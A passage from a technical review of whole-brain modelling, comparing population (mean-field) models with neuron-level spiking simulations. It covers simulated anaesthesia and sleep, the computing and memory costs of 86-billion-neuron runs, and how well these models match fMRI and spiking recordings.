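where $b$ is the current that one spike adds and $\tau_w$ is 500 milliseconds. At a steady five spikes a second, $W$ settles at 12.5 picoamperes if $b$ is 5, and at 300 if $b$ is 120. This step keeps a memory of recent activity but discards differences in adaptation between cells.

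The length of the time bin, $T$, is less well grounded. The 2018 model used 5 milliseconds and the 2019 model usually used 20, though 50 gave more realistic durations for periods of activity. With bins of 50 milliseconds, no neuron can fire more than 20 times a second, a rate that inhibitory cells can reach. Modellers therefore choose $T$ partly to suit the phenomenon.

Finally, Sacha and colleagues joined 68 cortical regions through a region-level connectome, with delays that depend on fibre length. Each region has an excitatory rate, an inhibitory rate and an adaptation current, so the model has 204 variables. The regions all have the same kinds of cells and differ only in their connections. All the long-range connections are excitatory.

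The covariances disappear at this point. Following them for all 136 firing rates would add 9,316 variables. External noise keeps the activity varying, but unlike the fluctuations it replaces, it does not depend on the population's size or current state. Bossard and colleagues suggest following only the covariances within each region, which would add three variables per region.

### Simulated anaesthesia and sleep

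Sacha and colleagues used this model to study why different anaesthetics and deep sleep all produce slow waves, in which the cortex alternates between activity and near silence. To model propofol, which keeps inhibitory channels open for longer, they lengthened the inhibitory decay time. They shortened the excitatory decay time for ketamine and xenon, which block the NMDA receptors that carry part of the excitatory signal. For deep sleep, they increased the adaptation parameter $b$, because low levels of the neuromodulator acetylcholine strengthen adaptation.

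They first tested a local circuit of 10,000 spiking neurons. After a 120-millisecond input, the circuit stayed active at the baseline settings, but activity died out if inhibition lasted longer, excitation was shorter or adaptation was stronger. In the averaged equations, the baseline circuit has two stable states, one silent and one active. Activity dies out because a large enough change in any of the three parameters removes the active state.

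Slow waves appear because adaptation changes over time. While the circuit is active, adaptation builds up until the circuit can no longer sustain its activity. During the silence, adaptation fades until sustained activity is possible again, and noise can then switch the circuit back on. The averaged equations also predicted how much adaptation would end the activity at each decay time. These predictions agreed well with the spiking network, although the network's transition was more gradual.

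For the whole cortex, the team used four settings:

| Setting | Inhibitory decay | Excitatory decay | Adaptation per spike ($b$) | Match between activity and wiring | Complexity of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 pA | Baseline | High |
| Propofol | 7 ms | 5 ms | 30 pA | Higher | Low |
| Ketamine or xenon | 5 ms | 3.75 ms | 30 pA | Not higher | Low |
| Deep sleep | 5 ms | 5 ms | 120 pA | Higher | Low |

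The match between activity and wiring is the correlation, across pairs of brain regions, between how closely their fMRI signals rise and fall together and how strongly they are connected. In human scans, this correlation rose under propofol and in deep sleep, but not under ketamine. The model reproduced this pattern but exaggerated the increase. Sacha and colleagues do not explain why their ketamine setting behaves differently.

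The complexity measure comes from experiments that stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response with EEG. A response that spreads widely and varies from place to place is hard to compress, so it scores high. In the model, the team applied a 50-millisecond pulse to one frontal region and ran each setting 60 times. The response spread across much of the cortex in the awake setting but faded quickly in the others. In people, complexity also falls in deep sleep and under propofol, midazolam and xenon. The human data in the comparison did not include ketamine.

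A more serious problem is that the drug settings also raise adaptation from 5 to 30 picoamperes. In the local circuit, changing the synapses caused slow waves even with adaptation held constant. In the whole-brain runs, both changed together, so we can't attribute the results to the receptors alone. Runs with stronger adaptation and normal synapses would show how much the receptors contribute.

Destexhe describes a similar model of psilocybin, which acts on a serotonin receptor and makes neurons more excitable by reducing their potassium leak. In the model, the reduced leak made brain activity more complex, as in people who have taken psychedelics.

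### Can a match identify the cause?

Lengthening inhibition, shortening excitation and strengthening adaptation all lead to slow waves and a less complex response, so no one could tell from those signals alone which change had caused them. Models without receptors can address the same findings. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* cites work that used the Ising model, a simple physics model whose units have only two states, to study the match between brain activity and wiring under anaesthesia. Other researchers used coupled oscillators to study how the brain's response to stimulation depends on its state.

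Bossard and colleagues accept this objection. They say a match shows that a proposed mechanism is compatible with the data and perhaps sufficient to produce them, but not that it is the real cause. They defend the model as a way to predict a drug's effects on the whole brain once laboratory work has established what it does to a synapse. Researchers can also test each step from synapse to whole brain separately, for example by comparing the averaged equations with a spiking network. Combining several kinds of measurement would narrow the possible mechanisms further, much as the match between activity and wiring distinguishes propofol from ketamine when complexity does not.

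This is a good defence for drugs like propofol, whose effect on synapses is well studied, but it helps less when the cause is unknown. Destexhe is more optimistic about such cases and gives an example from the visual cortex of monkeys, where two colliding waves of activity partly suppressed each other. A model in the same family reproduced the suppression, which in the model resulted from a difference in how strongly excitatory and inhibitory cells respond to input. That difference is a good candidate for the cause in monkeys, but an experimenter would have to alter it in real tissue to show that it is responsible.

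### A spiking region inside a population model

Another way to combine scales is to model one region neuron by neuron and the rest of the brain with averages. Bernstein Network's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* (2024) describes an interface that allows this kind of co-simulation by connecting The Virtual Brain to NEST, a program that simulates networks of spiking neurons. This approach would suit questions where cellular detail matters in only one place, such as the effect of stimulating a single region.

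The two programs have to exchange signals while they run. Converting the detailed region's output is easy, since the software can count spikes and pass on an average rate. Converting its input is harder, because a rate does not determine when individual spikes occur. A hundred neurons that each fire five times a second have the same average rate whether they fire together or at unrelated times, but a neuron that receives their spikes may respond very differently in the two cases. The modeller has to choose the timing, usually by generating random spikes at the required rate, which removes any synchrony in the incoming signal.

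NEST can also pass its results to LFPy, a program that calculates electric fields from neurons with realistic shapes. This makes it possible to simulate an EEG signal, which LIF neurons cannot produce themselves.

### Large-scale behaviour without averaged equations

A modeller can also study averages without writing down equations for them. Spiliotis and Siettos (2010), in *Coarse-Grained Analysis of Microscopic Neuronal Simulators on Networks*, apply a method called equation-free analysis to a random network of neurons that are either active or inactive. It has three steps:

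1. Choose values for the averages, such as 20% of neurons active, and create many detailed networks that have those values.
2. Run the neuron-level simulator on each network for a short time.
3. Average the results to see how the chosen values have changed.

Suppose activity rises from 20% to 21% in one set of short runs and falls from 15% to 14% in another. There must be an unstable steady state in between, near 17.5%. An ordinary simulation would never settle there, yet this state determines whether a disturbed network becomes active or falls silent. Modellers can also use similar short runs to measure the random drift in activity, and from that estimate how long the network will take to switch between stable states by chance, without waiting for a switch to happen.

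The method still assumes that suitable averaged equations exist, even if nobody can derive them. All the other details of the network must quickly come to depend on the chosen averages. Avitabile and Wedgwood (2016), in *Macroscopic coherent structures in a stochastic neural network*, found a case where the obvious choice of average fails. In their ring of neurons, a patch of activity can stay roughly in place or travel. The two kinds of patch look almost identical at large scale but differ in how firing, resting and recovering neurons are arranged inside them. The width of the patch is not enough to create the right starting networks, so Avitabile and Wedgwood also had to build in the arrangement of the cells.

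### Converting spiking models automatically

Deriving averaged equations for a new brain region takes a lot of specialised work, which is one reason many whole-brain models use the same equations everywhere. In 2026, Lorenzi, De Grazia and colleagues at the University of Pavia introduced Auto-MFM, a tool that automates this work. They explain in *Automated derivation of mean field models from spiking neural networks* that once a modeller has specified how the neurons respond and how the synapses work, a computer can in principle derive the equations.

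*New tool links cellular brain mechanisms to whole-brain activity* (Mendes, 2026) describes a tool called Auto-MFM. The user first reconstructs a circuit and simulates it in NEST, and Auto-MFM then produces population equations that can run in The Virtual Brain. Researchers tested it on a circuit from the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement. The equations closely matched the spiking network's average firing and its changes over time. They also altered the circuit's connections to imitate ataxia, a disorder of coordination.

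Bossard and colleagues describe a more flexible shortcut by Breyton and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network on spiking simulations to predict how a population's average firing rate and voltage change. The network correctly predicted chaotic activity that was absent from its training data. But such a network can fail on conditions unlike those it was trained on, and it does not show how a synapse's properties lead to the average behaviour. Auto-MFM keeps that connection, so a researcher can change a synapse's properties and follow the effect on the population. The test of Auto-MFM on the cerebellum only compared its equations with the spiking model they came from, so any mistake in that model would carry over into the whole-brain simulation.

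## What neuron-level simulation costs

Modellers who average over neurons still need neuron-level simulations to check their averages, but they usually simulate only a small circuit. The usual reason for not simulating every neuron in a human brain is that it takes too much computing. Two teams have now run networks with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, so simulations of that size are possible. The remaining questions are how much computing they take and what limits them.

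### The largest runs

The first of these networks is the Digital Brain, built by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai and described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. When the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute. That rose to 79 seconds at an average of 15 spikes a second and 119 seconds at 30.

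The team reports 47.8 trillion synapses, but probably counted each one twice. The model's cortical neurons receive 1,000 connections on average, and its cerebellar neurons, which make up 80% of the total, receive 100. That adds up to about 24 trillion connections. Each connection acts on two types of receptor, which would explain why the published figure is twice as high. Under either count, the simulated cortex is sparsely connected, since a real cortical neuron has about 7,500 synapses.

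| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | LIF | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LIF | 18,432 nodes | Not given |
| Human cortex on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | Whole supercomputer | Estimate only |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed, with branches | 145,728 nodes | Not given |
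| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point neurons | 32 GPUs | 15 |

Feng and colleagues ran CerebroSim on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much brain activity they simulated in that time, so readers can't compare CerebroSim's speed with the Digital Brain's.

The figures for JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, come from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. In their method, each GPU builds its own share of the network without contacting the others, so four GPUs can build their shares of a huge network without the rest being built. This shows how much memory the full network would need and how long it would take to build, but not how fast it would run. The largest network that Golosio and colleagues describe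 running had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. It was a random network, without the anatomy of a cortex. Futurism nevertheless reported that the Jülich team had shown that the full-size network could run on JUPITER.

The mouse cortex model is small compared with the others, but it simulates each neuron in far more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of 86 connected regions that includes each neuron's branches and the electrical signals along its membrane. The run on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, used one node for every 62 neurons, while each GPU in the Digital Brain handled about six million. This gap somewhat overstates the computing power that the added detail requires, because extra nodes can make a run faster as well as larger.

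Smaller models can also be slow. Bossard and colleagues cite a model of one human hemisphere that needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of activity, which is about 94 times slower than real time if all the cores work throughout. The model has millions of neurons, whereas the cortex of a real hemisphere has about eight billion. They also cite a detailed model of the touch area of rat cortex that takes about six days on 120 CPUs to simulate ten minutes of activity, or some 860 times slower than real time.

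Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 areas of macaque visual cortex only 15 times slower than real time. Their model includes one square millimetre of each area, with a natural density of neurons and synapses. At that speed, ten minutes of activity would take two and a half hours on 32 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, which a university department can afford. Cost becomes a problem for models of the whole human brain, or of neurons with realistic branches.

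### Memory and spike traffic

An LIF neuron needs very little arithmetic. Suppose that updating one takes 100 operations for each millisecond of activity, and that delivering a spike takes two operations at every synapse it reaches. With the Digital Brain's published figures and 7 spikes a second, one second of activity then needs

$$(86\times10^9)(1{,}000)(100) + (47.8\times10^{12})(7)(2) \approx 9.3\times10^{15}$$

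operations. The 14,012 GPUs can in theory perform 151 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they could finish the arithmetic in about 0.06 seconds. The actual run took a thousand times longer.

A neuron-level simulation spends most of its time fetching data and passing messages. When a neuron fires, the computer has to look up its targets, which are scattered across memory, and make a tiny change to each one. The processor spends much longer waiting for the data than calculating with it. Many targets are on other machines, so the spikes have to cross a network.

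CerebroSim shows how poorly neuron-level simulation suits a supercomputer. Feng and colleagues divided the brain among nearly 300,000 processes, each of which sent spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. The average message was 357 bytes long, but the network approaches full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages this small would use about 4% of the network's capacity if sent separately. The program performed 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum.

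Both teams reduced the traffic by reorganising it. The Digital Brain's designers placed groups of neurons that communicate heavily on the same GPU. They also sorted the GPUs into groups, with some acting as relays between groups, so that each GPU needed direct links to far fewer others. Feng and colleagues bundled small messages that were going the same way. They also made use of the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. If a spike is not due at its target for another 50 steps of the simulation, the computer can wait to send it until the network is quiet, as long as it arrives on time. These changes made CerebroSim between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as a version that used standard methods of communication.

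Adding more machines brings smaller and smaller speedups. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the program only about 1.5 times as fast, because the computers could no longer complete their communication while doing other work. In the Digital Brain, all the GPUs also have to wait for the slowest one at each step. A straight line through the Digital Brain's three run times suggests that simulating one second of even a nearly silent brain would take about 50 seconds.

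### The price of storing a particular brain

The list of synapses takes up most of the memory. At 12 bytes each, enough for a target, a strength and a delay of four bytes apiece, 100 trillion synapses fill

$$100\times10^{12}\times 12 = 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 1.2 petabytes. The Digital Brain's GPUs have 0.22 petabytes between them. By comparison, a population model with 400 regions needs a connection matrix of 400 × 400 numbers. At 8 bytes each, the matrix fills 1.3 megabytes, about as much as a photograph.

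CerebroSim avoids most of this storage by regenerating the list each time a neuron fires. The program calculates a starting number, or seed, from the neuron's identity and a few other values. A random-number generator uses the seed to produce the neuron's targets and the strength and delay of each connection. The program then delivers the spike and discards the list. When the same neuron fires again, the generator produces the same list. In a test covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of the original, with little effect on running time.

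CerebroSim can simulate 100 trillion synapses without storing them only because its wiring is random and a short rule can regenerate it. Nobody has such a rule for a particular person's synapses, so a computer would have to store each of them. The method also requires that synapses never change. If learning strengthened one, the program would have to store the new value, and after enough learning it would be storing all of them. CerebroSim therefore omits two things that a copy of an individual brain needs, the person's own wiring and synapses that change with learning.

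The Digital Brain stores its connections. Golosio and colleagues write that it keeps no information about individual synapses, but the Fudan team's supplementary material describes a table that records the source and weight of each one. The connections themselves are drawn at random. The part of the wiring specific to one person comes from an MRI scan of the team's leader, Jianfeng Feng, which gives the strength of the links between 23,863 voxels. Only 0.72% of the possible links exist, about four million, and at 8 bytes each their strengths fill 33 megabytes. Nearly all the memory holds randomly generated details, which may affect how the network behaves but were not measured in Feng's brain.

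A large enough computer could store real wiring. A list of 100 trillion synapses at 12 bytes each would take up 1.2 petabytes. The 18,432 LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim have about 9.4 petabytes of ordinary memory, nearly eight times that much. The list would fill all 1.2 petabytes of their faster memory. The program could read the synapses from ordinary memory instead, but it would run more slowly.

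Measuring the wiring would cost far more than storing it. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that a first complete connectome of a mouse would cost billions of dollars with the methods of the time, mostly to pay people to correct errors in the automatic tracing. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so even at $100 per neuron the map would cost $7 billion. The human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons. Copying a particular brain requires cheaper scanning and tracing more urgently than a faster computer.

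### How the estimate depends on detail

All the runs with billions of neurons use point neurons, which have no branches. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated how much computing power a human brain would need in real time at different levels of detail:

| Level of detail | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Population model | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology (ion channels, branching neurons) | 10²² |
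| Metabolome (concentrations of small molecules) | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ |

LineShine can in theory perform 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is enough for a spiking network on this estimate. The next level of detail would take about 3,700 such machines. Most participants at the roadmap's workshop favoured levels from spiking network to metabolome, and the metabolome level needs ten million times as much computing as a spiking network. Until neuroscientists know which details matter, nobody can say how much computing an emulation would need. Experience with CerebroSim also suggests that operations per second are a poor guide, since a machine that can perform enough of them may still move data too slowly.

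Joe Carlsmith gave a lower estimate in a 2020 report on the brain's computing power for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that more than 10²¹ are unlikely to be necessary. Nine of LineShine's nodes exceed the lower figure. But Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities with the right software, which might work quite differently from a brain. An emulation would also have to copy any inefficient parts of the brain's method, so it could need far more.

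### One run or thousands

A single run of the Digital Brain is expensive but affordable for a large laboratory. At its fastest, one second of activity takes

$$\frac{65 \times 14{,}012}{3{,}600} \approx 253\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

Simulating a ten-minute brain scan would therefore take about 152,000 GPU-hours, or 11 hours on the whole machine. At an assumed one dollar per GPU-hour, the run would cost $152,000. The Fudan team found that simulating ten times as many synapses per neuron takes about nine times as much hardware, which would be about 126,000 GPUs.

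But modellers usually need many runs, because they have to find parameters that match the data, check whether other parameters would match equally well, and repeat the work for each person. Trying a thousand settings on a ten-minute scan would occupy all 14,012 GPUs for about 15 months. The epilepsy team that uses The Virtual Brain needs only about 48 hours per patient. For that kind of work, Bossard and colleagues are right that large spiking models are impractical.

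The Fudan team also fitted only a small version of its model, with 200 million neurons (about 0.2% of the number in the full Digital Brain) and 100 connections per neuron. They then used the results to choose parameters for the full network. They report that networks of different sizes produce very similar BOLD signals. If so, fitting the small version is a sensible way to save money, but it also means that the other 99.8% of the neurons aren't needed just to reproduce BOLD signals.

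Cheaper hardware would make repeated fitting easier, and the gap in computation between neuron-level and population models varies. Bossard and colleagues point out that a small network of LIF neurons can take about as much computation to run as an elaborate population model. Limited computing power is a good reason to choose a population model for fitting hundreds of patients, but it is not evidence that the neuron-level approach is wrong. Running the Digital Brain in real time would not make it more accurate, and a population model that runs on a laptop can still misrepresent the brain.

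## How well neuron-level models match recorded brain activity

A neuron-level model of the whole brain might justify the resources it needs if it predicted brain activity better than less demanding models do. Critics say that such models are ineffective for macroscopic activity. Whether the critics are right depends on how the modellers used the recordings. It is easy to adjust a model until it matches a scan if the model is flexible enough. It is harder to predict recordings that weren't used in the adjustment, and hardest to predict what happens when someone changes the brain with a drug, a magnetic pulse or surgery. A model that predicts ordinary scans well can still get the effects of such changes wrong.

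### Fitting the Digital Brain to a scan

Nobody could fit 86 billion neurons separately to an fMRI scan. The Fudan team therefore assumed that the synaptic strengths of all neurons of one type in a voxel, or in one cortical layer of a voxel, follow the same distribution. The team then had to fit only the parameters of each distribution, which it did by data assimilation, a method that adjusts a running model step by step so that it follows recorded data.

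The resting scan of the team's leader, Jianfeng Feng, consists of 400 images taken 0.8 seconds apart. The program runs several copies of the model with slightly different synaptic strengths until the next image is due. It then compares each copy's predicted BOLD signal with the real one and corrects the strengths. In simplified form, the correction for one voxel is

$$g_{\text{new}} = g + K\,(y_{\text{scan}} - y_{\text{model}})$$

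where $g$ is the synaptic strength, $y$ is the BOLD signal, and $K$ is large if $g$ clearly affects the signal and small if the scan is noisy. Errors in other voxels also influence the correction.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* reports an average correlation of 0.93 between the model's BOLD signals and the recorded ones. The model's signals lagged slightly, so the team shifted them by two images, or 1.6 seconds, which gave the highest average correlation. This adjustment is minor, but it does affect the result. For a signal that repeats every 20 seconds, a 1.6-second delay would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.88.

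The main problem is that the team compared the model with the same scan it had used to set the synapses. The team had also filtered the scan to keep only fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second, which leaves only about 58 independent numbers per voxel over 320 seconds. The program could correct each voxel's synapses up to 400 times during the scan, so a match is no evidence that the model could reproduce the activity without those corrections.

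The team acknowledges that fitting BOLD signals is of limited use for validating the model. Running the same procedure on a population model with one or two variables per voxel would be a useful comparison. If that model also reached 0.93, simulating individual neurons would not have improved the match.

### The picture-rating task

In a second, more demanding experiment, the subject, who was one of the paper's authors, was scanned while looking at 30 pictures and rating how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10. The team fitted only the primary visual region to this new scan, by adjusting the current injected into its neurons. The rest of the model kept its settings from the resting scan, and activity spread from the visual region through the simulated connections.

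| Part of the brain | Average correlation with the scan |
|---|---|
| Primary visual region (fitted) | 0.98 |
| Cerebellum | 0.79 |
| Subcortex | 0.37 |
| Brainstem | 0.35 |
| Whole brain | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.53 is better evidence than the 0.93, because the team had not tuned most of the brain to the task scan. A correlation of 0.53 corresponds to about 28% of the variation in the signal. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the project, reported a correlation above 0.65 for the visual task, so the result may be sensitive to the details of the set-up.

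The match was better in regions with more connections to the visual region ($r$ = 0.68). The team takes this as a sign that brain architecture drives the spread of the signal, which is plausible. But that architecture comes from an MRI scan of the links between voxels, which a much simpler model could also use. One could pass the recorded visual signal along these links without simulating any neurons and see how much of the 0.53 remains.

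The team also used the model to predict the subject's ratings. It trained a linear formula to estimate ratings from the real brain's responses, then applied the formula to the simulated responses. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at $r$ = 0.575. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.69, but the standard calculation for 30 trials gives 0.27 to 0.77.

The Digital Brain's visual region received a signal reconstructed from the subject's own scan, and the formula had apparently been trained on the same 30 pictures. The result therefore shows that some information about the ratings was preserved as the signal passed through the simulated brain, not that the model judged the pictures itself. A proper test of prediction would use new pictures, and preferably people who hadn't built the model.

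### Do more neurons improve the match?

Averaging over the neurons in each voxel can explain why the 200-million-neuron version that supplied the Digital Brain's settings produces much the same BOLD signals as larger networks. That version has about 8,400 neurons per voxel on average, compared with 3.6 million in the full model. If the noise in different neurons is independent, averaging over 8,400 neurons already reduces it to about 1% of a single neuron's noise.

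The networks still differ at the level of individual cells. A neuron in the small version has 100 connections on average, while a cortical neuron in the full version has 1,000. To keep the average input the same, each synapse in the full version must be a tenth as strong. If the inputs are independent, the random fluctuations in their total are then about a third as large, which can change when a neuron fires even if the BOLD signal barely changes.

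The same group has nevertheless argued that scale matters. In *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) simulated the cortex and subcortex with up to 20 billion neurons. They fitted only a few input regions and let the model generate activity in the rest of the brain, so this is a better test than the 0.93 result. The match to a resting scan improved with more neurons and with more connections per neuron.

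| Neurons | Fitted regions | Correlation of BOLD signals | Correlation of coupling between regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Thalamus | 0.488 | 0.383 |
| 20 billion | Thalamus | 0.624 | 0.551 |
| 1 billion | Thalamus and four other regions | 0.668 | 0.554 |

Fitting four more regions improved the match slightly more than adding 19 billion neurons did, but it also tuned more of the simulated brain to the scan.

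Larger networks may do better simply because they average out more noise. Each simulated neuron receives its own random background current. If that is the only reason, the correlation should follow

$$r = \frac{r_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + N_0/N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $r_\infty$ is the correlation without noise, and $N_0$ is the network size at which noise and signal are equally strong. With $r_\infty$ = 0.635 and $N_0$ = 0.69 billion, this gives 0.488 for 1 billion neurons and 0.624 for 20 billion, exactly as reported. Two results can't confirm a formula with two adjustable constants, but they show that averaging could explain the whole improvement.

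Lu and colleagues accept that averaging may explain part of the effect, but argue that it cannot explain all of it because the match also rose steadily towards a plateau in regions they had not fitted. However, the formula predicts this plateau and should apply to unfitted regions too. To settle the question, they could run the 1-billion-neuron model 20 times with different noise and average the signals. If the match rises to about 0.62, the extra neurons only reduce noise.

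They also report that avalanches of activity in networks of at least a billion neurons follow a power law, as in real brains, while those in smaller networks do not. This is weak evidence because the fitted durations range only from 2 to 13 images and the sizes from 2 to 12. Their results on wiring are more convincing. When they gradually replaced the measured links between voxels with local ones, the match to the resting scan got worse. Realistic long-range wiring therefore improves the match, but it is known only at the level of voxels.

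### What CerebroSim shows

CerebroSim has as many neurons as the Digital Brain, but there is far less evidence that they behave realistically. Feng and colleagues simulated a normal brain and one with epilepsy, and plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million of the model's total, from four voxels in the area that processes touch. In the epileptic version, excitatory neurons fired in more irregular clusters, and inhibitory neurons followed them less closely. Firing in the normal version was more uniform and stable.

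The difference goes in a plausible direction, but Feng and colleagues judged it by looking at the plots and did not compare either version with recordings. They also note an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals, which they hope better models of blood flow will resolve. CerebroSim is mainly a computing achievement, and so far it provides no evidence for or against neuron-level models of macroscopic activity.

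The Digital Brain has at least been compared with a real brain. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) point out that it was the first simulation of its size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, but they write that its fMRI experiments "are only able to paint the brain in broad strokes".

### Matching spikes and scans together

The best evidence for neuron-level models comes from much smaller networks. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018) modelled the visual areas of one hemisphere of the macaque cortex in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*. This is the 32-area network that Golosio and colleagues later ran 15 times slower than real time. According to *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*, it consists of 254 populations of LIF neurons, all with the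 same electrical properties. Random spikes stand in for input from the rest of the brain.

According to an abstract in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), the model matches the frequency spectrum of spiking activity in the primary visual cortex and the way firing rates vary between neurons there. The abstract also reports that activity in the model spreads from higher visual areas back to lower ones, as in recordings, and that the areas' activity rises and falls together in a pattern similar to that seen with fMRI.

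Matching all of these at once is harder than matching BOLD alone, because settings that give the right fMRI pattern with the wrong firing rates would fail. One of these comparisons can't be made with a population model that has a single average rate per population, because it has no individual neurons whose rates could differ. The fMRI comparison is less impressive on its own, since part of the pattern follows from the wiring between areas.

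*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a human hemisphere. Its model represents each cortical area with one microcircuit, adapted to the local anatomy. The model has only 3.5 million neurons but 42 billion synapses, or 12,000 per neuron, compared with 1,000 in the Digital Brain's cortex. An article from EBRAINS reports that it predicts experimental data ranging from the spiking of single neurons to the fMRI coupling between areas. In the model, the effect of a single extra spike spreads through the network almost as fast as the delays between neurons allow.

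The same EBRAINS article describes another spiking model, by Johanna Senk and colleagues, that helps to explain a macroscopic signal. Pairs of cortical neurons usually fire with little correlation, but electrical signals recorded from the surrounding tissue can be highly coherent over some distance. Senk and colleagues simulated a patch of cortex four millimetres square and found that these two facts are compatible. Besides giving a smoother average, the larger network produced travelling waves, which the original microcircuit of less than a square millimetre did not.

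These models show that neuron-level simulation can be useful at larger scales. But they also suggest that a few million neurons may be enough for many questions about the cortex, so they are not a reason to build a model with all 86 billion neurons in the human brain.

### Travelling waves in a mouse cortex

In *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex*, Sun, Hazelden and colleagues (2025) used a model to test whether realistic wiring matters. They took the positions of 297,812 neurons in one hemisphere from a genetic map of the mouse brain and gave each neuron about 300 outgoing connections on average. They used data from tracing experiments to set the number of connections between each pair of small blocks of tissue, then chose which individual neurons to connect at random.

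They compared this network with two others in which each neuron kept the same number of outgoing connections. Neurons connected only to their nearest neighbours in one, and to random neurons anywhere in the cortex in the other. In the revised version of the study, random spikes arrived at the excitatory neurons of layer 4, where the cortex receives most of its input from the thalamus.

To measure waves, the team calculated the phase $\phi$ of the oscillation at each point, meaning how far it had got through its cycle. In a travelling wave, the phase changes steadily in one direction. The measure they used is

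$$\text{PGD} = \frac{\left|\,\overline{\nabla\phi}\,\right|}{\overline{\left|\nabla\phi\right|}}$$

where the bars are averages over the cortex. It equals 1 if the phase changes in the same direction everywhere, and is close to 0 if the directions cancel out.

The team tried 120 combinations of synaptic strength and input strength for each network. Realistic wiring produced the strongest large-scale waves on average, particularly between 4 and 30 cycles per second. Below 4 cycles per second, local wiring produced waves that were about as strong. Realistic wiring also had an advantage in the first version of the study, where layer 4 received a constant current instead of random spikes, but that advantage was largest below 4 cycles per second.

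The waves depended as much on synaptic strength as on wiring. With realistic wiring, they appeared when the synapses were weak, disappeared at medium strength as the neurons stopped firing in sync, and returned when the synapses were strong. A correct wiring diagram alone would therefore not be enough to predict the waves.

The model has no delays for signals travelling along axons, although these delays affect waves, and the measure misses rotating waves. Some simulated waves ran from front to back, as in recordings, but the team left a quantitative comparison with recorded waves to future work. The study shows that realistic wiring can make large-scale waves stronger, but it does not show that the model's waves match those of a mouse or that simulating individual neurons is necessary. The tracing data could equally well connect population models, and Roberts and colleagues obtained waves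 by connecting such models according to a human connectome.

### Predicting scans without neurons

Models without neurons can be extremely simple. A linear model predicts the next image from the current one:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of the activity in each region, the matrix $A$ contains the influence of each region on every other, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part the model cannot predict. Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models* that models of this type describe large-scale resting activity better than nonlinear ones.

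A linear model succeeds partly because BOLD signals change slowly. With only one region and $A$ = 0.9, the model predicts 81% of the variation in the next image but only 35% five images ahead. Any serious competitor has to outperform the simple guess that the next image will look much like the current one.

Linear models can work even though neurons are strongly nonlinear, partly because they describe averages over many neurons. The share of active neurons in a population follows a smooth curve, as in the Wilson–Cowan equations, and a straight line approximates that curve well enough as long as activity stays close to its usual level. Suppose the curve is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the input $x$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the active share rises from 50% to 62.2%, and the tangent line at the starting point predicts 62.5%. If the input rises to 3, the true share is 95%, but the line predicts an impossible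 125%.

*Information gain in the brain's resting state* compares brain activity to the weather. Air is turbulent and chaotic on a small scale, but a linear model with random input can forecast average pressure and temperature over large areas for a few days.

A linear model can describe data from a nonlinear process. *System identification and surrogate data analyses imply approximate Gaussianity and non-stationarity*, published in March 2026, describes resting fMRI as a linear system with many variables, driven by changes in arousal. It adds that a nonlinear process related to arousal could produce this apparently linear activity, because a linear model with enough variables can imitate a nonlinear one with few. Because arousal changes during a scan, one fixed set of statistics cannot describe the whole scan.

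If Nozari and colleagues are right, resting fMRI is a poor way to choose between detailed models. A neuron-level model and a population model can both behave almost linearly near a steady state, in which case the scan does little to favour either. This would also weaken the case for population models supported mainly by their match to resting scans.

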